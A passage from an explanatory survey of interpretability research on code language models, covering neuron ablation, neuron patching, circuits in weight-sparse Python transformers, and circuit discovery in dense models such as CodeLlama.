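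Wilam also reports each construct at the layer where its effect peaks, which favours the selected coordinates. If ablation had no real effect and Δ varied randomly between layers with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of 28 independent values would still average about −0.04. A fair control would also report each random set at its own best layer. The seven peaks all fall between layers 18 and 21, which is some evidence against pure noise. But concept-only sets vary in size from layer to layer, and larger sets tend to produce larger effects, so the peaks may occur where the sets are largest.

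Comparing log-probabilities across two kinds of prompt raises a further complication. If ablation slightly lowers the raw score for a token, the token's log-probability falls by that amount times 1 − P, where P is its original probability. A reduction of 0.1 therefore lowers the log-probability by about 0.01 when P is 0.9 and by about 0.08 when P is 0.2. If the token after a real construct is much easier or harder to predict than the token after a keyword in a comment, identical disturbances would give a nonzero Δ. Ablating random sets of neurons controls for some of this, but only with enough draws to estimate their average effect.

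The set sizes in the table also fit poorly with the hypothesis that a small, separate set of neurons carries each concept. The 473 coordinates for `Try` make up 13% of that layer's MLP output, and ablating the smallest sets had no measurable effect. The set for `Import` comes closest to being both small and important, with 2% of one layer's output and a relative effect of 5%.

The test could also have missed a real effect, because Wilam silenced one layer at a time and the other 27 may carry enough information about the construct to compensate. Ablating a construct's coordinates in every layer at once would be a stronger test of necessity, but it would also cause more general damage and require equally large random sets for comparison.

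### What a double dissociation requires

Wilam calls this result a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. For example, damage to one area of the brain might impair speech but not face recognition, while damage to another does the reverse.

To link a set of neurons to import statements, a study needs to show that ablating the set harms imports and largely spares loops, and that ablating a different set does the reverse. If imports were simply more fragile, so that every kind of damage hurt them more than loops, ablating an "import set" would produce the first result even if the set had nothing to do with importing. That difference in fragility can't explain the second result, because there the ablation harms loops and spares imports.

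Wilam's criterion requires that ablating the selected coordinates lower the target's probability more on real constructs than on checker prompts, and that this difference exceed the difference for random coordinates. This tests for a single dissociation, because it includes no second ablation that harms the checker prompts and spares the construct. It also never compares constructs, so ablating the `Import` coordinates might impair the model's predictions of `while` loops just as much. The smallest design that could produce a double dissociation would ablate the `Import` set and the `While` set separately and measure both constructs each time.

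The language experiments come closer, although Yin and colleagues don't use the term. In Llama, ablating Java's neurons reduced Java performance by 44.4% and raised Go performance by 1.6%, while ablating Go's neurons reduced Go performance by 87.7% and left Java unchanged. Qwen shows the same pattern, with some effect on the other language, so Java and Go depend on at least partly separate neurons in both models. Python and JavaScript don't show this separation in Llama, because ablating the Python neurons harms both.

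*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested broader abilities in general models. Ablating neurons selected for a language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The ablated models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. Ablating neurons for physical reasoning instead left models that wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Language and physical reasoning have much less in common than two constructs of the same grammar, so this result doesn't make it likely that `for` and `while` also rely on separate neurons.

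### Repairing a model through one neuron

Older work changes neurons instead of silencing them. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) introduced MINT, a method for correcting code models that predict the wrong next token. MINT's success does not necessarily show that single neurons store programming knowledge.

MINT first scores the hidden MLP neurons by how much they contributed to the wrong token, using activations and gradients much as PLS does. It then computes a direction s that points from the wrong token towards the right one in the space the model uses for its output. For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, it tries replacing the weights r with

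r′ = (r + αs) / (1 + α)

where α sets the strength of the change. It keeps the neuron that does most to close the probability gap between the two tokens, and repeats the process if necessary, up to five times.

Gu and colleagues usually needed to patch only one neuron to correct a failure. In StarCoder2-3B, patching raised the share of tokens that matched the reference on a set of short Python tasks from 81.0% to 93.5%. But they distinguish the neurons that cause a failure from those that can solve it, and they patch the latter. An MLP neuron adds a vector to the residual stream whenever it is active. If the new weights turn that vector towards `while`, the neuron will make the model more likely to write `while`, whatever the neuron did before.

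A control in the same paper supports this reading. Gu and colleagues replaced the contribution scores with random numbers, so that MINT chose from ten arbitrary neurons, and it still consistently solved the failures. Editing a neuron can evidently fix a prediction even if that neuron had no particular role in producing it.

Repairs through random neurons did spread less to other prompts. Gu and colleagues built a benchmark of related prompts, such as those on which the model would write `for` and the repair should make it write something else. In CodeGen-2B, repairs through high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on related prompts by 67.5 percentage points, against 0.8 points for random neurons. They also changed accuracy on unrelated prompts more, by 15.6 points against 0.1. The likely reason is that high-scoring neurons are active on many prompts, so a patch to one of them affects many prompts,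 including some unrelated to the original mistake.

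## Complete circuits in Python models trained with few connections

The experiments described so far searched already trained networks for the neurons behind a concept. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers on Python while keeping nearly every weight at zero, then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a simple coding task. Nine connections were enough for one task, closing a string with the right quotation mark.

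Training a model with few connections should push it to store each concept in fewer places. A hidden neuron in a dense model reads from every coordinate of the residual stream, so it can read a concept spread across hundreds of them. A neuron that can read from only a few coordinates would miss most of that concept.

### One weight in a thousand

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with all the weights in use and reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They also left each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron without connections tends to stay inactive.

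The models keep one dense component, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The table alone can't solve a task in which two prompts end in the same token but need different answers.

The training data is also unusually clean. Models of the GPT-4 family wrote all 35 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are deliberately simple and repetitive Python and 25 billion are closer to ordinary code. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple part would make circuits easier to observe in small models, but they didn't test how much it helped.

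Each node in these circuits is a single hidden MLP neuron, a single coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes, or a single attention channel. An attention channel is one coordinate of the query, key or value vector that an attention head computes at each token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones to decide how much weight each gets, then averages their values using those weights. An edge is a single nonzero model weight, so one neuron that reads from one residual stream coordinate and writes to another makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges.

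### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python. These are some of them.

| The model chooses between | The right answer depends on |
|---|---|
| `")` and `')` | which quotation mark opened the string |
| `]` and `]]` | whether the list is nested |
| `.add` and `+=` | whether the variable started as a set or a string |
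| `in` and `:` | whether the loop is a `for` or a `while` loop |
| `:` and `(` | whether the code has a `lambda` or a `def` |
| `enumerate` and `range` | whether the loop has two variables or one |
| `'r'` and `'w'` | the name of the file to open |

Several of these tasks concern Python constructs, though none covers `import`, `try` or `break`. Each task covers only one consequence of a construct. For example, handling a `for` loop includes choosing `in` over `:` and indenting the line after the loop header, but these are separate tasks. The nearest thing to a circuit for the loop itself would be whatever the circuits for those two tasks have in common.

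To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues attached an on/off switch to every node. A switch that is off fixes the node's activity at its average over the training data, which is mean ablation. Each switch has a trainable number behind it, and the node stays on while that number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. An on/off step has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Afterwards, a search adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15. A model that gave both answers an equal chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The whole procedure runs 256 times for each model and task with different settings.

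The same switches apply to every prompt and token, so the result is a single circuit for the task. This is stricter than Li and Subramani's method, which extracted a separate circuit for each example. Gao and colleagues allow one adjustment to the pruned model, rescaling and shifting its output scores, but they are unsure whether it is justified.

Mean ablation also detects components that patching would miss. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name changes from pair to pair. Patching copies activity between the two prompts in a pair, which leaves the name unchanged, so it does not detect the components that carry the name. Mean ablation fixes those components at their average activity, which removes the name and shows that the model depends on them.

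### Closing a string

In the unfinished line `print("for sale`, the next token should be `")`. The tokeniser treats the openings `("` and `('` as single tokens.

In the model's first MLP layer, hidden neuron 863 responds to `("` and hidden neuron 2790 responds to `('`. Both write to coordinates 985 and 460 of the residual stream. Their contributions have the same sign at coordinate 985, which therefore marks an opening quote of either type, and opposite signs at coordinate 460, which therefore distinguishes double quotes from single quotes.

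| Token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 | Coordinate 985 | Coordinate 460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | quiet | quiet | near 0 | near 0 |
| `("` | active | quiet | positive | positive |
| `for`, `sale` | quiet | quiet | near 0 | near 0 |
| `('` in a single-quoted string | quiet | active | positive | negative |

Gao and colleagues call coordinates 985 and 460 neurons, but they are output dimensions of the MLP layer. The layer's hidden neurons separate double quotes from single quotes, whereas coordinate 985 encodes whether a token is a quote and the sign of coordinate 460 encodes which kind. Wilam's survey ignores sign, so it would miss what coordinate 460 encodes.

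The last token now has to find out what happened at the opening quote. Attention head 82 in layer 10 does this. Its key comes from coordinate 985 and its value from coordinate 460, while its query is a positive constant. The weight on token i is

aᵢ = exp(q kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q kⱼ)

Suppose q·k is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The quote then gets exp(6) / (exp(6) + 20), or about 95%, of the attention, so the head's output is close to the quote's value. The head writes this output to coordinate 83, which is then positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and the model outputs the matching token.

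This mechanism accounts for all 12 nodes and 9 edges in the circuit. The nodes are the two coordinates that the neurons read, the two neurons, coordinates 985 and 460 (each counted twice, where the MLP layer writes it and where the head reads it), the head's query, key and value channels, and coordinate 83. Each neuron has one edge in and two out, which makes six edges. The other three lead into the key, into the value and out of the value. The query needs no edge because it is constant.

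However, the query is only approximately constant. Across the training distribution, replacing it with a fixed number raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A description that treats the query as constant therefore captures about 82% of the query's effect on loss.

Coordinate 83 is also highly specific on ordinary training text. In the layer's output, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues picked it as an especially clean example. The nine edges don't explain why it returns to zero after a string closes. With a constant query, the head would keep attending to the opening quote, so other connections presumably cancel the signal. The task can't be used to find them because every prompt stops before the string ends.

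### Counting brackets by averaging

The model has to close a nested list like `[[5, 3` with `]]` and a flat list like `[5, 3` with `]`. The circuit Gao and colleagues found does this with an average and a threshold.

Three coordinates of the token embedding mark an opening bracket. A value channel in head 125 of layer 2 adds them up, so it is active at each `[`. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight. The head therefore writes the average of the bracket signal over the text so far to coordinate 1249. For m opening brackets in n tokens, this average is c × m / n, where c is the channel's value at each opening bracket.

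In layer 4, this average feeds the query of head 80. The head also has an attention sink, an extra constant in the denominator of the attention formula that absorbs attention without contributing any value. When the average is low, nearly all of the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. When it is high, real tokens outweigh the sink, and the head writes a positive value to coordinate 1079, which makes the model produce `]]`.

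An average of brackets measures depth poorly because it also depends on the length of the text. In this invented example, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.15.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | yes |
| short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | yes |
| long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | no |
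| flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | no |

Both failures occur in the real model. When Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. When they lengthened a nested list, the activity of coordinate 1249 fell and the model began to write `]`. They ran the long-list test on the unpruned network, which is evidence that the intact model averages too. A list of active neurons would be unlikely to lead anyone to look for this mistake.

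Gao and colleagues found that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same averaging mechanism, but this result is weak evidence for it, because many ways of tracking brackets would get worse as the opening bracket gets farther away. The stray-bracket attack would be a better test, since a model that matched brackets within the current statement should ignore a bracket in a comment, but Gao and colleagues report that attack only for the sparse model.

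The diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues call it simplified, and it omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. The omitted channels, in layer 3, repeat essentially the same computation and strengthen coordinate 1249, while the omitted neurons, in the last MLP layer, strengthen the final output. To remove these parts without losing the behaviour, the researchers had to rescale two of the remaining nodes by hand. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the omitted parts only amplify. Replacing layer 3's contribution to coordinate 1249 with a multiple of layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting that contribution. Amplification therefore seems to account for most of what layer 3 adds to the coordinate.

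### Finding the type of a variable

The third circuit concerns a fact specific to one program, whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. A function begins with `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and `current` appears again many lines later. The model should then continue with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

Gao and colleagues think the model retrieves the type of the variable `current` in two steps. At the token `set()`, head 73 in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies in the name `current`, so that position now holds both the type and the variable's name. When `current` reappears, head 26 in layer 6 uses the name as its query, matches it to the name stored at `set()`, and copies the type to the position of the later `current`. The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels.

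No neuron in this description represents "is a set". The model moves information about a token from one place to another, and all seven channels belong to attention heads. The main path of the bracket circuit has no hidden MLP neurons either. A survey of MLP activity, such as the one Wilam ran over 106 concepts in this model, could therefore detect the main parts of either circuit only through their effects on later MLP layers.

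The circuit also solves an easier problem than tracking types in general, because the variable in this version of the task is always called `current`. Gao and colleagues wrote a harder version in which the name varies, but did not describe its circuit. A few channels can distinguish one familiar name from everything else, but matching arbitrary names would probably need more channels.

### Twenty circuits pruned, three explained

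Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that had the same prediction error on Python. In aggregate across all 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. This is good evidence that the training method produces more compact circuits, since the pruning method and the tasks were the same for both models.

The nine-edge circuit is unusually small. In the paper's comparison of models with different widths and sparsities, the average circuit has roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. That is well under 1% of the 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights in these models, but far too many to take in at a glance. The nine-edge circuit was also cleaned up by hand, because the pruning method leaves in some nodes with hardly any effect.

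The averages are geometric means, which can hide large differences between tasks. For example, two circuits with 10 and 10,000 edges have a geometric mean of about 316. Gao and colleagues don't give a size for each task, so readers can't tell from the paper whether most tasks have compact circuits or a few very small ones lower the average. They did release the circuits, and OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, which documents the release, describes files sorted by model and task.

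Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks to explain because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. They call their explanation for strings confident and the one for brackets reasonably confident. For variable types, they describe only what they believe from inspecting the circuit. Their confidence thus falls as the tasks appear more complex. They report that in more complex tasks generally, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models.

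The three circuits come from two different models. According to OpenAI, the string circuit is from an older model with 118 million parameters, which the team trained by a somewhat different method, and the other two are from a model with 475 million.

Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges that touch each circuit's main components, whether or not the task uses them. If a component has few other connections, a researcher might find its circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

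| Circuit | Main components | Edges touching them | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | about 10 |
| Variable types | 7 attention channels | 100 | about 14 |
| Brackets | 6 channels | 283 | about 47 |
| Brackets, omitted parts | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 | about 21 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without prompts designed for the task. They doubt that this is possible for the bracket circuit. The other 32 edges in the string circuit also limit what we can say about specificity, because they may be nearly inert or may let the same neurons help handle dictionaries or comments.

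Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating their nodes and leaving the rest of the network running. Performance on the tasks collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also reports that the model fails when the string circuit's few edges are deleted. Together with the pruning result, these findings address both necessity and sufficiency, which few of the studies of dense models attempted. Gao and colleagues describe no comparison with ablating random sets of nodes of the same size, although ablating such small sets would probably do little damage in these models.

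Gao and colleagues don't report a test of whether each circuit is specific to its task. They don't say how ablating one circuit affects the other 19 tasks, or how many nodes the circuits share. The bracket and variable-type circuits belong to the same model, and the heads named for brackets (125 and 80) differ from those named for types (73 and 26), which is a small hint of specificity. The two circuits could still share coordinates of the residual stream or nodes that the descriptions omit.

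The pruning method is also open to doubt. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but argued that the extracted circuits don't match what the model computes.

### What single weights do across all of the training text

A circuit shows what a weight does on one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has an identifiable role across all the text a model was trained to predict. They started from the weights instead of choosing behaviours in advance, which avoids selecting for simple tasks.

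For each sampled MLP weight, the researchers set it to zero and recorded how much the model's prediction changed at every token. They gave the places with the largest changes to another language model, which wrote 100 candidate Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For example, one function returns true if the current token is a digit.

To score a function, the researchers kept the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3400 and removing the weight everywhere raises it to 2.3410.

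| Where the weight stays in place | Loss | Share of the damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| where the function is true | 2.3401 | 90% |
| where the function is false | 2.3408 | 20% |

The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.20, which is 0.80. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all tokens. A function that is true at random can score at most about 0.5.

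Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse models and two dense ones. The sparse models are OpenAI's Python model and one that Drori trained on simple stories. The dense models are a counterpart of the story model with the same architecture, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

| Model | Passed on the same text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
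| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest column is the most informative because testing on new samples removed nearly all of the dense models' apparent successes but left a substantial number in the sparse ones. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML version of the study, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, so the ranking of the four models is more trustworthy than any single figure.

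The two story models give the fairest comparison, with 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The study has no dense counterpart for the Python model, although OpenAI released dense models trained on the same Python data. Part of the gap arises because a dense model divides its work among many more nonzero weights, so each one has less effect and its role is harder to detect. About a quarter of the sparse weights with a large effect passed reliably, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

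The successful functions show that these weights are mostly sensitive to the text itself. Most functions check a single token, and few go beyond two or three neighbours. One weight in the Python model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`, and restoring it at just those tokens removes all the damage. The test doesn't include checker prompts, so the weight may respond only to these keywords and not to importing in general.

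Some weights depend on context. One weight in the string circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. Functions that examined only the current token scored no better than −0.98 for this weight, but letting them look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. The functions could not express conditions such as being three levels deep in a list, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as lower bounds on how many weights have a describable role.

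A single neuron can also combine several narrower concepts. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for different kinds of number, including those with one, two and three digits. The label "number neuron" describes the neuron's activity accurately but leaves out these finer distinctions.

### From sparse models to dense ones

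No widely used code model is weight-sparse, so these circuits are of limited use unless they also help explain dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer to convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalised conversion errors and bad predictions in hybrid runs, where one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

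They then found the quote-type coordinate in a bridged sparse model, changed it from its double-quote value to its single-quote value, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. For a coordinate that tracks whether the current line should end in a colon, the same procedure raised the probability of a colon after `return True`, though less steeply.

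This is a causal result about a dense model, but it doesn't locate the concept in a few of that model's neurons, because the translator turns a change to one sparse coordinate into a change across the dense model's residual stream. It suggests that quote type corresponds to a direction in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried two coordinates, both chosen by hand, in a four-layer dense model.

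They also compared the models' losses token by token. The correlation between a sparse and a dense model was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models with different random starting weights. Models that learned the same data can be expected to make similar errors, since some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so this is only weak evidence that the circuits are similar.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, but the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered and don't form blocks, so these models can't use that speed. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion outside them. Gao and colleagues suggest several ways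 to improve efficiency, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones.

Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it better at predicting code and easier to prune to small circuits. With the width fixed, allowing more nonzero weights improved prediction but made circuits larger. Training on more text also improved prediction and generally made circuits larger. Circuit size therefore depends partly on the constraints on the model, and a model that has learned more of Python may use a larger circuit for the same task.

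Scaling past tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge, according to the abstract of Gao and colleagues' ICML 2026 paper. Another approach starts from an existing model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that further training can make a transformer's attention orders of magnitude sparser, which suggests that much of the original attention was redundant. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to extract circuits efficiently through a sparse decomposition of weights.

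## Circuits in ordinary dense code models

Most code models in use are dense, so researchers also look for circuits in models that had no special training. They usually start from two prompts that differ in a single token.

```python
sizes = [3, 4
sizes = (3, 4
```

The first prompt needs `]` to close it and the second needs `)`. Suppose the model's score for `]` minus its score for `)` is +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the second prompt but replaces one component's output with its value from the first. If the difference rises from −4 to +1, that component closes 62.5% of the 8-point gap. Repeating this for every component and position shows where the model carries the bracket type but, as with resampling, does not show where it carries information that the two prompts share.

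Patching one component at a time can also understate the effect of components that work together. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) compares prompts in which a neighbouring function is finished with prompts in which it is a stub. In two of three code models, patching a group of 19 attention heads together had 1.41 and 1.53 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. In the third, the combined effect equalled the sum.

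### Searching millions of edges

A large model has too many edges to patch each one separately. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For a component with value x on the first prompt and x′ on the second, the estimate is

effect ≈ (x − x′) × slope

where the slope is how fast the score difference changes with the component's value at x. As Seth and colleagues explain, a single forward and backward pass gives the estimates for every edge.

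The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose x is 6, x′ is 0, and the score difference rises by 1 for each unit of x up to x = 3, then stays flat. The true effect is 3, but the slope at 6 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients average the slope over many steps between 0 and 6. Half the steps have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so the estimate becomes 6 × 0.5 = 3.

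Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask for each edge instead. If yⱼ is component j's output on the real prompt and ỹⱼ its output on the altered one, the next component receives

z yⱼ + (1 − z) ỹⱼ

A mask z of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces the edge's value with its value from the altered prompt. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, so that few edges remain and the output probabilities stay close to the full model's. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1. Gao and colleagues used similar masks on nodes, but trained them to produce the right answer rather than the full model's answer.

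Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes sentences with the right name. With 200 examples and 96.6% of edges removed, edge pruning took 46 minutes, and its circuit's output diverged from the full model's by 0.25, where 0 is a perfect match. A greedy search that tests edges one by one took over five hours, and its divergence was 0.92. Simple attribution patching took 21 seconds, but its divergence was 3.47, so a circuit from the fastest method may be a poor description of the model.

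### Two early circuits

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak published a circuit for a simplified version of Python docstring completion. Docstrings are the comments that describe a function's arguments.

```python
def resize(load, size, files, last):
    """Resize the images.

    :param load: first setting
    :param size: second setting
    :param
```

The next word should be `files`. Their model had four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They traced how the model finds the answer by patching in altered argument names. In the function's first line, two heads copy information about `size` forward to the position of `files`. At the last `:param`, another step adds the information that `size` was the argument described most recently. Two heads in the final layer then match the two copies of `size` and output `files`.

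The circuit has eight attention heads. With every other head patched, it chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. It therefore kept 64% of the model's advantage over chance. Adding three more heads to the circuit raised its score to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised the model's score to 72%, so some heads were making it worse at this task.

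The model seems to have a second method, which is to count the `:param` lines and choose the argument in the same position. Heimersheim and Janiak also narrowed the task by adding extra arguments to the function so that counting would give the wrong answer. The circuit therefore covers only one of at least two ways the model seems to solve the original problem.

The heads aren't dedicated to single jobs, either. One of them copies information from preceding tokens in the function's first line, but in the docstring it attends to the word that followed an earlier `:param`. *Docstring official*, documentation for software that reproduces the circuit, also notes that the original test patched whole heads, not the specific connections between them. The test therefore supports the choice of heads more than the proposed connections. Because the model has no MLP layers, it has no neurons in the usual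 sense and can't show whether a few neurons would be enough.

Bhaskar and colleagues scaled the search up to CodeLlama-13B, a code model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as `((not False) and False) or (False and True)`. They extracted one circuit from prompts with an instruction and another from prompts with three worked examples.

| Edges kept | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
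|---|---|---|
| all 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| 1,041, found with an instruction | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| 1,464, found with examples | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| the 653 in both circuits | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges and performs within three percentage points of the full model on its own kind of prompt. The two circuits share 653 edges, while random circuits of the same sizes would share less than one on average. This is good evidence that the model uses many of the same components for both kinds of prompt.

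The instruction circuit had similar accuracy to the full model, but their answers matched on 90% of prompts, not all of them. If both always answered True or False, the model was right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4% of prompts, and the reverse was true on 3.6%.

The circuit is also less compact than its share of edges suggests, because its nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. A single edge into an MLP layer brings in thousands of neurons. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the circuit by hand and consider full interpretation an open challenge.

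### One head for closing parentheses

A line such as `print(str(str(12` needs three closing parentheses, and CodeLlama has a single token for `)))`. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied how CodeLlama-7B chooses among the tokens for two, three and four closing parentheses. To see which token each component promotes, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the component's output by the matrix the model uses to score tokens.

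The two attention heads that stood out both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open. Head 0 in layer 30, or L30H0, favours the correct number of parentheses, while L27H24 always favours two. L27H24 helps when the answer is two and hurts otherwise. Researchers who tested only lines ending in `))` could easily mistake it for a general bracket-closing head.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, extended this to seven models and to four sub-tasks, which need one, two, three or four closing parentheses. When they read the output of attention head L30H0 alone, it was almost 100% accurate on all four, better than CodeLlama-7B's average of 96%. No neuron was similarly accurate across the sub-tasks. In CodeLlama, 852 neurons reached 70% accuracy on one sub-task, six on two, and none on three or four.

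An MLP neuron has little ability to promote one token separately from similar ones, because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One CodeLlama neuron promotes `)))` and `))))` when its activation is positive and `)` when it is negative. Its activation averaged −1.04 on prompts that needed one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that needed four. These activations distinguish the two cases, but whenever the neuron promotes `))))` it also promotes `)))`. An attention head can write different vectors for different prompts, so it doesn't have this limit.

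Rai and colleagues conclude that the model adds up the outputs of many unreliable components and fails when the wrong outputs outweigh the right ones. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three-parenthesis cases from 0% to 100%, while strengthening sixty neurons had no effect.

This shows that a few heads can be enough to correct the behaviour, but not that the model depends on those heads or that only they would work. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. The rest of the model was still running, so this doesn't strictly test whether the heads are sufficient on their own.

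Strengthening twenty heads in CodeLlama lowered its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, from 30.48% to 29.87%, a difference of one problem. This small drop is some evidence that the intervention doesn't damage other coding abilities, but it doesn't show which other constructs the heads help with.

The prompts also limit the result. Within each sub-task, Rai and colleagues varied only a three-digit number, so the 150 test prompts are nearly identical. A head could score 100% on all four sub-tasks by tracking how many times `str` appears. Miller and colleagues used more varied prompts, with up to twelve opening parentheses, and CodeLlama's errors all came on lines with nine to eleven of them. Parentheses inside strings would be a useful test, especially since Gao and colleagues caused a sparse model to make an error by putting a bracket in a comment.

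The logit lens also detects only components that directly favour the answer, so it would miss a neuron that counts open parentheses and passes the count to L30H0. The number of neurons is uncertain too. Rai and colleagues give CodeLlama's total as 131,072, which equals 32 layers times the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, but each MLP layer in this model has 11,008 hidden units, or 352,256 across the 32 layers.

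### Following a variable to its value

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied variable binding, a concept that depends on several lines of code. Each of their programs is a chain of assignments followed by a question.

```python
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, and the line `b = j` is a distraction. The programs in the study have 17 lines and need up to four steps. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 of these programs, and it answered over 99.9% of new ones correctly.

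To find the circuit, they changed the number at the start of the chain, here the 2, patched the model's activity on the changed program into its run on the original, and checked whether it gave the new number. For programs whose answer comes after the second line, the main route uses eight of the model's 96 attention heads. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 handle the first step, three in layers 7 to 9 handle the next two, and three in the last layer bring the result to the end.

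When the answer is on the first line, the model usually takes a different route and copies the number straight to the end in the first layers. It learned this shortcut early in training and kept it. An account based on a single circuit for "variable binding" would therefore leave out how the model handles some of the programs.

Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions in the model's 512-dimensional residual stream that carry the numbers and 26 that carry the variable names. Swapping only those directions between programs produced the expected answer 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. These are strong results for causal tests, but they don't show that a few neurons carry this information, because each direction can draw on all 512 dimensions.

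The numbers of directions exactly match the 10 digits and 26 letters in the programs, which suggests that the model uses roughly one direction per symbol. If so, a model that handles thousands of variable names may need a much larger space or a different encoding. This model also learned only variable binding, so its circuit can't show whether binding would be separable from loops or imports in a general code model.

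Wu and colleagues describe related earlier work by Davies and others, who used several arithmetic tasks to locate variable binding in nine attention heads and one MLP layer of LLaMA-13B, a general language model.

### Significant circuits with small effects

Kumar and colleagues' programming-language circuits show why the share of behaviour recovered matters as much as a significance test. Six circuits of up to 40 components beat random sets. The table compares how far each of the six moved the model from Python towards another language with the full gap between prompts in the two languages.

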